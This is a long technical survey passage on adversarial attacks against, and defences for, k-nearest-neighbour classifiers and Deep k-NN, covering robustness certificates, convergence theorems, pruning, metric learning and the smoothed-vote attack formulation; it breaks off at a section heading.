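On average, GeoAdEx's perturbations were 11%, 8% and 4% smaller for k = 3, 5 and 7. The gradient attack was narrowly better on three data sets at k = 7, but these differences are within the experiment's margin of error, as are several of GeoAdEx's narrow wins. The gradient attack's wins are also a little odd, because GeoAdEx starts from the result of a gradient attack and keeps it unless it finds a smaller perturbation. Presumably the gradient attack had different settings or data splits when it ran alone.

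GeoAdEx usually takes longer than other attacks, sometimes ten times longer or more. On the Australian data, it took about 56 minutes for 100 inputs, compared with 11 minutes for the gradient attack and six for the greedy programs. With only about a second per input, at least one other attack was faster and more effective on the Australian and Diabetes data. With more time, GeoAdEx beat the second-best attack by 10% on Australian, 15% on Covtype and 20% on Diabetes. It keeps expanding its search as long as time remains, whereas extra time hardly improved the other attacks.

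The outward search has the greatest advantage when the classes overlap. In the Gaussian data, two synthetic classes overlap so much that 3-NN labels only about two-thirds of test points correctly. At k = 7 on these data, the mean perturbation was 0.043 for GeoAdEx, 0.157 for the greedy programs and 0.220 for the region-based attack. Where the classes mix, small cells with the other label can appear almost anywhere, as on the line, and often very close to the input. The outward search is unlikely to miss them, but the other two attacks search around particular training points and can miss a nearer cell defined by a different combination of neighbours.

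To test this explanation, Sitawarin and colleagues varied the distance between the centres of the two Gaussian classes. GeoAdEx's advantage grew as the classes moved closer together. They found the same pattern on the real data sets when they compared GeoAdEx with the two other cell-based attacks. If the classes are well separated, the nearest cell with another label is likely to lie near a group of points with that label, where the simpler attacks already search.

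### A certificate for any odd k

Wang and colleagues also extended their plane-distance certificate to larger k. Let h = (k + 1)/2, the number of votes needed for a majority. For each other-class point t and same-class point s, let C(s, t) be the distance from the input to the plane midway between them, or zero if the input is already at least as close to t. The certificate is calculated in two steps:

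1. For each t, take the h-th largest value of C(s, t) over all s, and call it D(t).
2. Take the h-th smallest value of D(t) over all t.

The attacker needs at least h other-class points among the k nearest, which leaves room for at most h − 1 same-class points. Each of those h other-class points must therefore be closer to the input than all but at most h − 1 of the same-class points. To bring an other-class point t that close, the input must cross the plane between t and each same-class point, with at most h − 1 exceptions, so it must move at least D(t). Even if the attacker uses the h points with the smallest D(t), the input must move at least the largest of those h values.

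For the input at 2 on the line, h = 2. The blue point at 4 has a D of 0 because only one red point is closer to the input than it is, and the attacker can leave that red point in place. For the blue point at 8, the three largest plane distances are 5, 3.5 and 2, so its D is 3.5. The second smallest D is therefore 3.5, which equals the true radius.

The certificate requires no quadratic programs, and its running time does not depend on k. It also works with more than two classes if all classes except the original one are treated as a single class, because the original label can lose only if it has no majority, which requires at least h votes for other labels.

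The certificate is usually less exact in many dimensions. It checks each point from another class separately, but the attacker has to find a single input that is close enough to h of them at once. This may require extra distance, which the certificate does not account for, and a larger h adds conditions that must hold together. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 100 correctly classified MNIST images of 0s and 8s. The figures are mean l2 norms.

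| k | Certificate | Greedy quadratic programs | Straight line towards a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 2.894 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 3.718 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 3.903 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 4.085 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 4.173 |

Wang and colleagues call the bounds tight. That is fair for k = 1, where the upper bound from the better attack is 10% above the certified lower bound, but for k = 9 the gap is 73%. Between k = 1 and k = 9, the true mean radius could have risen by as much as two-thirds or fallen by about an eighth, so the experiment does not show whether a larger k makes the classifier more robust.

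Results from other attacks do not settle the question either. GeoAdEx's mean perturbation on the Diabetes data rose from 0.079 at k = 3 to 0.120 at k = 7, but on the Gaussian data it stayed at about 0.04. The rise could mean that the classifier became more robust, or that the attack missed more cells as their number grew. In theory, a large enough k does help, but Wang and colleagues judged the required k too high for practical use in their 2018 analysis, which introduced astuteness.

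### Verification by abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, runs a calculation on whole ranges of values at once. To verify a k-NN prediction, it replaces the input with a box containing every input the attacker could produce and computes a range for the distance to each training point. These ranges show which points could be among the k nearest, and so how many votes each label could get. If only one label can win, no attack within the box can succeed.

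Suppose the attacker can move the input at 2 by up to 1 unit, to anywhere between 1 and 3. Its distances to 0, 3 and 4 are then at most 3, and its distance to the blue point at 8 is at least 5, so the point at 8 cannot be among the three nearest. At most one of the three votes can be blue, so the method certifies the red label.

With a budget of 3, the input can be anywhere between −1 and 5. The distance to 8 ranges from 3 to 9, and the distance to 3 ranges from 0 to 4. These ranges overlap, so the method cannot rule out a second blue vote and does not certify the input, although the true radius is 3.5. It does not account for all the distances depending on the same input. When the input is at 5, the point at 8 is 3 units away, but the points at 3, 4 and 6 are all closer.

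A method like this is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input whose label an attack could change, but incomplete, because it fails to certify some robust inputs. Zonotopes, which are richer descriptions than plain ranges, keep track of some of the links between distances and can certify more inputs. However, they have to approximate squares, so plain ranges occasionally certify an input that zonotopes cannot. On several standard data sets, a verifier that uses both certified more than 90% of inputs against changes of up to 2% in each feature, for k = 1, 3, 5 and 7.

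Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025) removed the incompleteness in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*. Their method divides the attacker's region into hypercubes and builds a graph that records which training points can come before which others in order of distance. Paths of k points through the graph represent possible lists of neighbours, and the method checks which label each list would give. It certifies an input if and only if no attack within the budget can change the label. Ranzato and colleagues report significantly higher certification rates than earlier methods, and say that the method still scales. Repeating an exact test with different budgets would also locate the robustness radius as precisely as needed, which could show whether a larger k helps on a given data set.

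## When nearest-neighbour classifiers can be robust: the role of k and of class separation

Whether a larger k makes a classifier more robust depends mostly on whether the classes overlap. Several theorems about very large training sets show that if the same input can have either label, the robustness radius of k-NN shrinks to zero as the training set grows, unless k grows too. They also show that a single neighbour is enough for robustness when the classes are well separated.

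### Accuracy and astuteness

These theorems assume that training and test data are drawn at random from the same distribution. At each input x, label 1 has probability η(x) and label 0 has probability 1 − η(x). Where the features determine the label, η(x) is 0 or 1. Elsewhere it is in between, as when two abalones with the same shell measurements can differ in age. The Bayes optimal classifier always predicts the more probable label. No classifier using the same features can be more accurate, so statisticians treat it as the ideal, although η is unknown in practice.

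The astuteness of a classifier at radius r is the probability that it labels a random example correctly and that its robustness radius at that example is at least r. At r = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. If 60% of examples are red, a classifier that labels everything red has astuteness of only 60%.

### A small fixed k fails when labels are uncertain

In the 2018 analysis that introduced astuteness, Yizhen Wang and colleagues proved a negative result about k-NN. (Lu Wang led the separate group that computed exact radii for digits.) Take an input x where η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that η varies continuously near x and that the inputs have a density, so they do not pile up on single points. Then for any fixed k, the robustness radius at x converges to zero as the training set grows. The proof goes as follows:

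1. Choose a distance ε, however small. Inside the ball of radius ε around x, pick m smaller balls that do not overlap and in which both labels remain possible.
2. Take enough training data that each small ball almost certainly contains at least k points. The k nearest neighbours of each ball's centre then lie inside that ball. No two centres share a neighbour, so their votes are independent.
3. If label 1 has probability at least p in all the balls, then all k neighbours of a given centre have label 1 with probability at least p^k. The chance that this happens at none of the m centres is at most (1 − p^k)^m, which approaches zero as m grows.
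4. The same argument works for label 0. With m large enough, the ball around x almost certainly contains one place where the classifier predicts 1 and another where it predicts 0. One of these differs from the prediction at x, and it is at most ε away.

Suppose the minority label has probability 0.1 near x, and k = 3. The three nearest neighbours of a probe (one centre in the proof) all have the minority label with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Among 5,000 independent probes, the probability that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.999^5000, or 99.3%. An attacker needs only two of the three neighbours to have the minority label, which happens with probability 0.028, so fewer than 180 probes give the same 99.3%.

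Accuracy on ordinary inputs does not reveal this lack of robustness. If the minority label has probability 0.1 everywhere, the Bayes classifier is right 90% of the time. With unlimited data, 3-NN is right 87.8% of the time and 1-NN 82%, yet both have a robustness radius of zero everywhere.

However, the theorem concerns the limit, and real data can be far from it. If the minority label has probability 0.01 and k = 9, only about one group of neighbours in 80 million has a wrong majority. No realistic training set has that many separate groups near one input, so a modest k can be quite robust in practice when label noise is rare.

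### How fast k would have to grow

Yizhen Wang and colleagues also proved that if k is of order √(d n log n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of training points, the robustness of k-NN approaches that of the Bayes classifier. Each vote then averages so many labels that, with high probability, the votes in all balls containing k training points are simultaneously close to their expected values. An attacker searching near the input is therefore unlikely to find a misleading majority produced by chance.

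The theorem requires a very large k. For 60,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels, the formula gives about 22,700 neighbours, ignoring constants. The theorem covers only two classes, and with ten digits such a k would be unworkable, because each digit has only about 6,000 training images and most of the neighbours would have to be other digits. The training set would need roughly 150 million images for k to fall to 1% of its size. Wang and colleagues left open whether k has to grow so fast.

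### Separated classes need only one neighbour

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, studied r-separated distributions, in which any two inputs from different classes are more than 2r apart. For such a distribution, some classifier has an astuteness of 1 at radius r. They proved that the astuteness of k-NN at this radius approaches 1 as n grows, provided that k/n tends to 0, which holds even for k = 1.

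For 1-NN, the argument needs only the triangle inequality. With enough data, almost every test input has a training point of its own class within some tiny distance γ. If an attacker moves the input by up to r − γ, that training point is at most r away. Every training point of the other class started more than 2r away, so it is still more than r + γ away, and the nearest neighbour has the right label. The theorem guarantees astuteness only at radii slightly below r because the argument covers attacks of size up to r − γ.

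Class separation does not guarantee that a histogram classifier is robust, even though its accuracy approaches that of the Bayes classifier as data accumulate. This method cuts the space into cells, splits any cell that contains too many training points, and takes a majority vote within each cell. In Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's example, half the data are positive and spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, and the other half are negative and lie between 0.5 and 1. The gap of 0.25 makes the distribution 0.1-separated. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 contains no training points, so the classifier gives it the default label, negative. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.1 can push any positive input above 0.15 into that cell. These inputs make up a fifth of the data, so the astuteness is 0.8, and more data do not improve it. With 1-NN, the boundary lies near 0.375, which is more than 0.1 from both classes,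 so the attacker cannot push any input across it.

They also tested both methods on half-moons, a standard artificial data set of two interlocking crescents, using an exact attack on each classifier. Without noise, the astuteness of 1-NN at an l-infinity radius of 0.1 rose towards 1 as the training set grew, while the histogram's settled around 0.5. This is probably because the histogram's cells shrink as data accumulate, leaving more empty cells near the positive crescent.

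The positive result for 1-NN is consistent with the negative theorem for fixed k, which requires both labels to be possible near the input. When the classes are separated, the minority label has probability zero, so p^k is also zero and no number of probes will find a wrong vote. Yizhen Wang and colleagues also proved that k-NN becomes astute in regions where the label is certain. But with any label noise, even one wrong label in a thousand, a fixed k loses this protection in the limit.

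### When the Bayes classifier is the wrong target

The growing-k theorem guarantees only as much robustness as the Bayes classifier has, which may be little. Suppose 45% of examples are red points at 0, 10% are blue points at 1, and 45% are red points at 2. The Bayes classifier labels all of them correctly, and so does 1-NN, with boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.6 can push all of them across a boundary, so 1-NN has an astuteness of zero at that radius. A classifier that always predicts red has an astuteness of 0.9.

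Yang and colleagues introduced a better target, the r-optimal classifier. It starts with one region for each label. The regions must be at least 2r apart and, within that limit, contain as many examples of their own label as possible. The classifier then gives each region's label to every point within r of it. At r = 0, this is the Bayes classifier.

They proved that no classifier has higher astuteness. For any classifier, the set of inputs it labels red with a radius of at least r must be at least 2r from the corresponding blue set. This is because, on a straight line from an input in the red set to one in the blue set, the first stretch of length r is red and the last is blue, and the stretches cannot overlap. Every classifier therefore yields regions that meet the distance condition, and none can capture more than the best such regions. In the example, the regions must be 1.2 apart, so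 they cannot include both the blue examples and the red ones, and the best choice keeps only the red.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri constructed a more extreme case in which the more probable label alternates so rapidly that it changes within distance r of every input. The Bayes classifier then has an astuteness of zero, while a classifier that always predicts the same label has an astuteness of one half.

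Maximising astuteness can mean misclassifying a whole class, which is a serious problem if the blue examples are malignant tumours or malware. A single value of r also suits data poorly when they are crowded in some places and sparse in others. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, therefore proposed a target that never sacrifices accuracy. It agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever data occur, and everywhere else it assigns the label of the nearest place where they do. In the example, this puts the boundaries back at 0.5 and 1.5. All the examples keep their correct labels and a radius of 0.5, whereas the r-optimal classifier mislabelled the blue ones to increase the radius by 0.1.

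An algorithm is neighbourhood consistent if it approaches this new target for every distribution. The 2021 paper proves that k-NN does so if k grows faster than log n while remaining a vanishing share of n. A slower rate is not enough, as a counterexample shows with inputs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x. Labels near the midpoint are almost evenly split, so if k is only a multiple of log n, the chance that the less likely label wins the majority among k neighbours falls too slowly, and there are enough groups of neighbours for this to happen in some of them.

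This condition is much milder than the one from 2018. When a training set grows from 60,000 points to six million, log n rises from 11 to about 16, while √(n log n) increases twelvefold. Because the two results have different targets, the new one does not strictly answer the question that Yizhen Wang and colleagues left open, but it suggests that the square-root rate is faster than necessary.

### Removing the training points that cause trouble

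A defender can also keep k = 1 and change the training set. Yizhen Wang and colleagues proposed Robust 1-NN, which works in three steps:

1. For each training point, poll a large number of its neighbours, and give it a confident label only if the majority is overwhelming.
2. Mark the point for keeping if its own label matches the confident label and every training point within r has that confident label too.
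3. Keep the largest possible set that includes all the marked points and has no two differently labelled points within r of each other. Run ordinary 1-NN on what remains.

The number of neighbours in the first step grows only with log n. In the experiments, it was about 157 for 2,000 training points, and at least 95% of those neighbours had to agree. With unlimited data, the classifier's robustness radius is close to r in dense regions where one label clearly dominates.

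The experiments compared Robust 1-NN with ordinary 1-NN and with two versions of adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the stored data. The half-moon dataset had 2,000 training points in two dimensions. The abalone dataset had 500, with seven physical measurements used to predict whether an animal was older than 10.5 years. The MNIST dataset had 1,000 images each of 1s and 7s. Against white-box attacks, Robust 1-NN was the most accurate method on half-moons and abalones at every attack size. On MNIST it was slightly less accurate than the others under small attacks and more accurate under large ones. Black-box attacks, built using stand-in classifiers, were weaker but gave a similar pattern.

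The theory predicts this difference, because the method needs many training points relative to the number of dimensions. In 784 dimensions, 2,000 images are very few, and the growing-k formula gives a k of about 3,450, which is more than the whole set. The measured accuracies are also upper limits, because the attacks were not the strongest possible. One moved inputs straight towards the nearest point of the other class, and the others followed the gradient of a surrogate.

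Yang and colleagues' defence, adversarial pruning, has a simpler rule. It removes as few training points as possible so that differently labelled points are at least 2r apart, then trains any classifier on the rest. If an edge joins every two differently labelled points that are closer than 2r, the task is to delete the fewest points that leave no edges, which is the minimum vertex cover problem. In the red and blue example, the method deletes the blue points because they make up 10% of the data and the red ones make up 90%.

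With two classes, every edge joins a point in one class to a point in the other, so a standard matching algorithm solves the problem in O(m√n) time for n points and m edges. With three or more classes, the problem is NP-hard. A greedy method still separates the classes, but it may delete up to twice as many points as necessary.

Yang and colleagues measured the gain on nine two-class data sets, with features scaled from 0 to 1 and r = 0.3 in the l-infinity norm. The table shows the mean smallest perturbation after each defence, divided by its value without a defence, so a ratio above 1 is an improvement. They used the exact attack for 1-NN, except with adversarial training on large data sets, and the approximate attack for 3-NN.

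| Data set | 1-NN, adversarial training | 1-NN, Robust 1-NN | 1-NN, pruning | 3-NN, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.64 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.20 |
| Cancer | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| Covtype | 0.61 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 3.31 |
| Diabetes | 0.83 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 2.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0 and 6 | 0.90 | 1.93 | 2.59 | 1.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 3 and 5 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
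| Fourclass | 0.93 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| Half-moon | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.78 | 1.92 |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.13 |

Pruning improved robustness on all nine data sets, and for 1-NN it always matched or beat Robust 1-NN. Adversarial training, a standard defence for neural networks, made 1-NN less robust on eight of the nine. The points it adds near the boundary give 1-NN more small cells, whereas pruning leaves fewer.

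These ratios make a defence that sacrifices accuracy look better than it is, because they count only inputs that the classifier labels correctly. A classifier that always predicted red would have an infinite ratio. With r = 0.3, the definition requires the classes to be 0.6 apart in at least one feature, which is most of the available range. On data with few features, pruning to meet this requirement can delete much of a class. Yang and colleagues chose 0.3 to balance robustness and accuracy, but the best balance will differ between data sets.

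In their 2020 paper, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that pruning followed by k-NN approaches the r-optimal astuteness for any distribution, again provided that k/n tends to zero. They also tested pruning on noisy half-moon data, using r = 0.1 for pruning and a radius of 0.09 for the attacks. The astuteness of 1-NN approached 0.8, and that of the histogram approached about 0.7.

### Learning a more robust distance

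Instead of deleting points, a defender can learn a new distance, such as a Mahalanobis distance. Training its matrix only for accuracy can reduce robustness, because a matrix that magnifies a feature tenfold also magnifies an attacker's changes to that feature tenfold.

ARML, the robust alternative from Lu Wang and colleagues, computes a lower bound on the robustness radius at each training example. It uses only the other examples as stored points, because otherwise each example would be its own nearest neighbour. It then adjusts the matrix to increase the bounds. Computing each bound in full would be slow, so ARML samples one nearby point of the same class and one of another class at every step. Stretching all directions equally leaves the bound unchanged, so the method cannot increase the bound just by enlarging the whole space.

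The table compares ARML with the Euclidean distance and two older learned distances, neighbourhood components analysis (NCA) and large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN). It shows 1-NN error rates without an attack and under the best possible attack with an l2 norm of 1.

| Distance | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.3% | 27.4% | 14.5% | 60.6% |
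| NCA | 2.5% | 45.2% | 11.6% | 83.4% |
| LMNN | 3.2% | 99.9% | 14.2% | 99.1% |
| ARML | 2.4% | 22.2% | 12.7% | 56.8% |

LMNN is about as accurate as the Euclidean distance on ordinary digits but almost useless under attack. ARML was the most robust of the tested distances on all six data sets, but its advantage over the Euclidean distance was often small. On Pendigits, a set of handwritten digits recorded with a pen, it reduced the error at a radius of 0.2 from 34.7% to 34.4%.

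For k = 11 the bounds are too loose to measure the improvement exactly. On MNIST with ARML and a radius of 1, an attack caused errors on 7.7% of digits, while the certificate could not rule out errors on 27.6%. With the Euclidean distance, the figures were 10.4% and 36.0%.

Letting the distance measure vary across the input space has not clearly helped. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* reports no significant overall difference in accuracy between its local distance and several global ones on 13 data sets. When test inputs contained random noise, a simpler global rescaling of the features worked better.

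### Are real classes separated?

If real classes were separated, 1-NN would be robust given enough data, without pruning. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between classes in four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet. The table gives the smallest l-infinity distance between images of different classes, next to the attack size that researchers usually test.

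| Data | Smallest gap between test and training images | Smallest gap within the training set | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

All the gaps are more than twice the attack size, as separation requires. The SVHN figures exclude three of 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar exceptions. Yang and colleagues concluded that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on these data sets, and that the apparent conflict between the two comes from current training methods. They acknowledge that gaps in a finite sample do not prove that the underlying distributions are separated.

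The measured gap between classes on MNIST would allow a classifier to withstand any l-infinity attack of up to about 0.36, but the exact computations on MNIST showed that much smaller attacks fool 1-NN on many digits. This is because the ideal classifier in the proof compares an input with every possible image of each class, while 1-NN compares it only with the training images. The gap therefore protects an input only if a training image of its own class is close by, and in 784 dimensions the nearest image of the right class may be almost as far away as the nearest image of a wrong one.

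More data may not solve this at any realistic scale. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a family of distributions in which the sign of one coordinate always matches the label, so a learner easily finds a perfectly accurate linear classifier. Each distribution also has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. But if an attacker can flip that sign, a robust classifier has to rely on the other coordinates, where the labels follow an arbitrary pattern on the corners of a cube. A learner can learn the pattern only at the corners in its training set, and 30 coordinates already give about a billion corners. Natural images are surely less arbitrary than this, but class separation alone does not show that a robust classifier can be learned.

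### Intrinsic dimension

The difficulty depends more on how the data spread locally than on how many coordinates they have. Doubling the radius around a query doubles the number of data points inside it if the points lie along a curve, and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. In general, the number grows by a factor of 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the local intrinsic dimension. ℓ can be small even when the data have thousands of coordinates.

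Amsaleg and colleagues linked ℓ to how far an attacker must move a point. To turn a query's 100th nearest neighbour into its nearest one, the attacker must move that point towards the query by about 1 − (1/100)^(1/ℓ) of the original distance. This is 60% for ℓ = 5 but only 14% for ℓ = 30. In high dimensions, the 100 nearest points are all at nearly the same distance from the query, so a small move changes their order.

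Amsaleg and colleagues stated that any move slightly larger than this amount would always succeed. Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, showed that success is probabilistic because the distances are random. For the 100th neighbour, a move of exactly the stated size works only about 37% of the time. The dependence on ℓ remains after this correction, and Furon's formula for the full distribution closely matched measurements on six collections, four of which contained a billion points each. ℓ was often above 30 for image features with 2,048 coordinates, and mostly below 5 for three other collections with about 100 coordinates.

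*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, infers that high intrinsic dimension makes nearest-neighbour predictions riskier. This is true for similarity search, where the output is the order of the results. For a classifier, the risk also depends on the labels, since swapping one neighbour for another with the same label leaves the vote unchanged. High dimension does most harm where nearby points have mixed labels, as even a small perturbation can then change the majority.

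### The best rates any classifier can achieve

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, use minimax rates to show how much robustness is possible when classes overlap. These rates describe how the best classifier performs on the worst distribution of a given kind. The researchers measure performance by the excess risk, which is the error under attack minus the Bayes classifier's error without an attack. Up to a factor of two, the excess risk equals the ordinary excess error plus the probability that a random input lies within r of a place where the classifier's label changes.

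The rates depend on how smoothly η varies, expressed by an exponent β, and on how rare nearly even labels are, expressed by an exponent α. If η is equally smooth in all directions and αβ is below 1, the best achievable excess risk is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

The first term is the usual error from learning from n examples in d dimensions, and it shrinks as n grows. The second does not depend on n, so an attacker can cause this error even if the distribution is known exactly. It arises where η crosses one half only over a small region, in which the other label is more probable. A classifier that ignores this region makes errors there even without an attack, while one that follows it is vulnerable at every input near the region's edge. The same trade-off applied to the blue examples between the two red groups.

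For d = 1, β = 1 and α = 1/2, the terms are n^(−1/2) for the sample size and r^(3/4) for the attack. Ignoring constants, an attack radius of 0.01 gives an attack term of about 0.03. The sample-size term falls to the same value at roughly 1,000 examples, so more data beyond that bring little benefit. If η is rougher in some directions than in others, the roughest direction alone determines the attack term.

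Zhang and colleagues also proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict. In the same setting, with an attack radius of n^(−1/2), a classifier with the best ordinary rate has an excess risk under attack of order n^(−1/3), while the best possible order is n^(−3/8). The ratio of these two rates is only about 1.8 at a million examples, but it grows without limit as n increases. This result does not contradict the finding of no necessary conflict in image data, because that finding assumed separated classes, while the distributions here let η pass through one half.

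The classifiers that attain these rates divide the space into cells, fit a polynomial to the labels in each cell, and predict 1 where the polynomial is at least one half. Larger cells smooth away small patches, and the right cell size increases with the attack radius. Zhang and colleagues choose the size by attacking candidate classifiers on held-out data. These are not nearest-neighbour classifiers, and the paper does not prove that any form of k-NN attains the same rates.

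They compared their polynomial method with pruned k-NN and Robust 1-NN on 569 breast tumours, using three features measured from images of cell nuclei. Averaged over attack radii from 0 to 0.08 and 100 random splits, the error was 6.4% for the polynomial method, 8.9% for pruned k-NN and 9.6% for Robust 1-NN. Two adversarially trained neural networks had errors of 6.8% and 7.0%. Both nearest-neighbour methods had higher errors than the other three at every radius, including zero, so part of their disadvantage was lower accuracy even without an attack.

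## Deep k-nearest neighbours: a defence and the attack on it

A k-NN classifier that compares raw pixels is inaccurate on complex images, while a neural network is accurate but easy to fool. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, tried to combine their strengths. Deep k-NN replaces a trained network's final decision with a vote among the training examples nearest to the input at each layer. It also gives each prediction a credibility score, intended to expose adversarial examples.

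### Looking up neighbours in every layer

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called a representation. Two images with very different pixels can have similar representations, and vice versa. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Many users treat the largest of these numbers as the network's confidence. This is unreliable because networks often give an adversarial example the wrong label with more confidence than they gave the original image the right one.

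Papernot and McDaniel reasoned that an adversarial example's nearest training images must change from the correct class to the wrong one somewhere inside the network. If a slightly altered panda ends up with the label "school bus", its nearest training images in the early layers should still be mostly pandas, while those in the last layers are buses. Disagreement between layers would be a warning sign. To avoid this disagreement, an attacker would have to make the image resemble a bus from the first layer onwards, before later layers can amplify a small change, and this might require visibly altering what the picture shows.

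To classify an input, Deep k-NN finds the k training images at each layer whose representations have the highest cosine similarity to the input's. For each possible label, it counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity.

Deep k-NN turns the count into a score using a statistical method called conformal prediction. The defender sets aside some labelled examples as a calibration set and computes the nonconformity of each example's true label. The score of a candidate label is the share of calibration examples whose nonconformity is at least as high as the candidate's. Deep k-NN predicts the label with the highest score, and that score is called the prediction's credibility.

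Suppose the network has four layers and k = 75, which gives 300 neighbours. If 294 are 5s and six are 3s, the label 5 has a nonconformity of 6. If 200 of 750 calibration examples have a nonconformity of 6 or more, the credibility is 200/750, or 0.27, although 98% of the neighbours agree. Credibility therefore measures how the agreement compares with that of ordinary inputs. Sitawarin and Wagner later found similar figures on MNIST, where agreement of about 98% gave a credibility of 0.275.

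### The evidence for the defence

Papernot and McDaniel tested Deep k-NN on MNIST, on the SVHN house numbers and on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes. On unaltered images, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the network's. It also gave low credibility to images unlike its training data. When they gave the MNIST classifier pictures of letters, the average credibility was 6%, while the average softmax confidence was 33%. When they gave the house-number classifier CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 15% and 52%.

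They then ran three standard attacks on the underlying networks and gave the resulting images to Deep k-NN. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the network's error. The basic iterative method repeats this in small steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest l2 change that makes the network misclassify the image. The table shows accuracy on the altered images.

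| Attack | MNIST, network | MNIST, Deep k-NN | SVHN, network | SVHN, Deep k-NN | Signs, network | Signs, Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 27.1% | 54.9% | 9.3% | 28.6% | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| Basic iterative | 0.7% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 17.9% | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% | 4.7% | 80.5% | 3.0% | 74.5% |

Deep k-NN recovered most of the labels after the Carlini–Wagner attack, probably because this attack barely crosses the network's decision boundary and leaves many neighbours in the original class. After the iterative attack, it was still wrong more than 80% of the time. Most of its wrong predictions had low credibility, so a defender could have rejected many of them. But all three attacks targeted only the network and ignored the neighbours.

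Papernot and McDaniel therefore also tried an adaptive attack, designed to defeat this particular defence. It picks a guide image, the training image of another class whose first-layer representation is closest to the input's. It then alters the input, within an l-infinity budget, to bring its first-layer representation as close as possible to the guide's. Later layers depend only on the first layer's output, so if the first-layer representations match, the later ones should too.

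This attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits at a budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of house numbers at 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel nevertheless described Deep k-NN as robust to it, because the successful images were ambiguous or actually showed the wrong digit. That may excuse some of the defence's failures, but they did not measure how many of the altered images people would still read correctly. The attack was also needlessly strict, because it was designed to copy one particular image's representation, when an attacker only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class.

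### Replacing the hard vote with a smooth one

The vote itself has no useful gradient, so an attacker who wants to aim for enough neighbours directly needs a smooth surrogate.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, built a surrogate for 1-NN. Their "soft-min" version averages the labels of all training points, giving a point at distance r a weight proportional to e^(−r²), whereas 1-NN returns the label of the closest point. Suppose there is a red point at 0 on a line and a blue point at 2. Blue's share of the weight is 31% for a query at 0.8 and 40% for a query at 0.9. True 1-NN labels both queries red, but an attacker can see from the surrogate that moving right helps. Papernot et al. applied the fast gradient sign method to the surrogate and used the resulting images against real 1-NN.

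The soft-min is a poor model of a vote with k = 75, because the closest points receive most of the weight, whereas in a real vote the 75th neighbour counts as much as the first. In their 2019 attack, Sitawarin and Wagner modelled the vote more closely. A training point has one vote if its distance from the input is below a threshold η, the distance to the k-th neighbour, and no vote otherwise. They replaced this abrupt step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

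σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αu)).

The constant α controls the steepness, and they set it to 4. For an input z and a change d, the attack on a single layer of distances is to minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ σ(|xᵢ − (z + d)| − η),

while keeping d within the budget and all pixels between black and white. The xᵢ are m chosen training points, called guide samples. The weight wᵢ is 1 for a guide sample of the class the attacker wants and −1 for one of the original class. Minimising the sum pulls wanted points inside the threshold and pushes the others out. A wanted point 0.5 beyond the threshold contributes 0.88 to the sum, and moving 0.1 closer lowers this to 0.83, although the point still has no vote. Gradient descent can follow this slope until the point does get one.

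Deep k-NN has a separate vote in each layer, so the full objective adds them up:

Σⱼ Σᵢ wᵢ σ(|fⱼ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(z + d)| − ηⱼ).

Here fⱼ is the representation at layer j, scaled to length 1, and ηⱼ is that layer's threshold. The network is differentiable, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the whole sum with respect to the pixels. The quadratic programs that solve plain 1-NN exactly do not apply here, because boundaries that are flat in representation space are curved in image space.

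To save time, Sitawarin and Wagner simplified the attack by fixing each threshold at its average over the training set and choosing the guide samples once, at the start. For Deep k-NN, the guide samples were the 75 training images of one wrong class that were closest to the input in the first layer.

### The attack on MNIST

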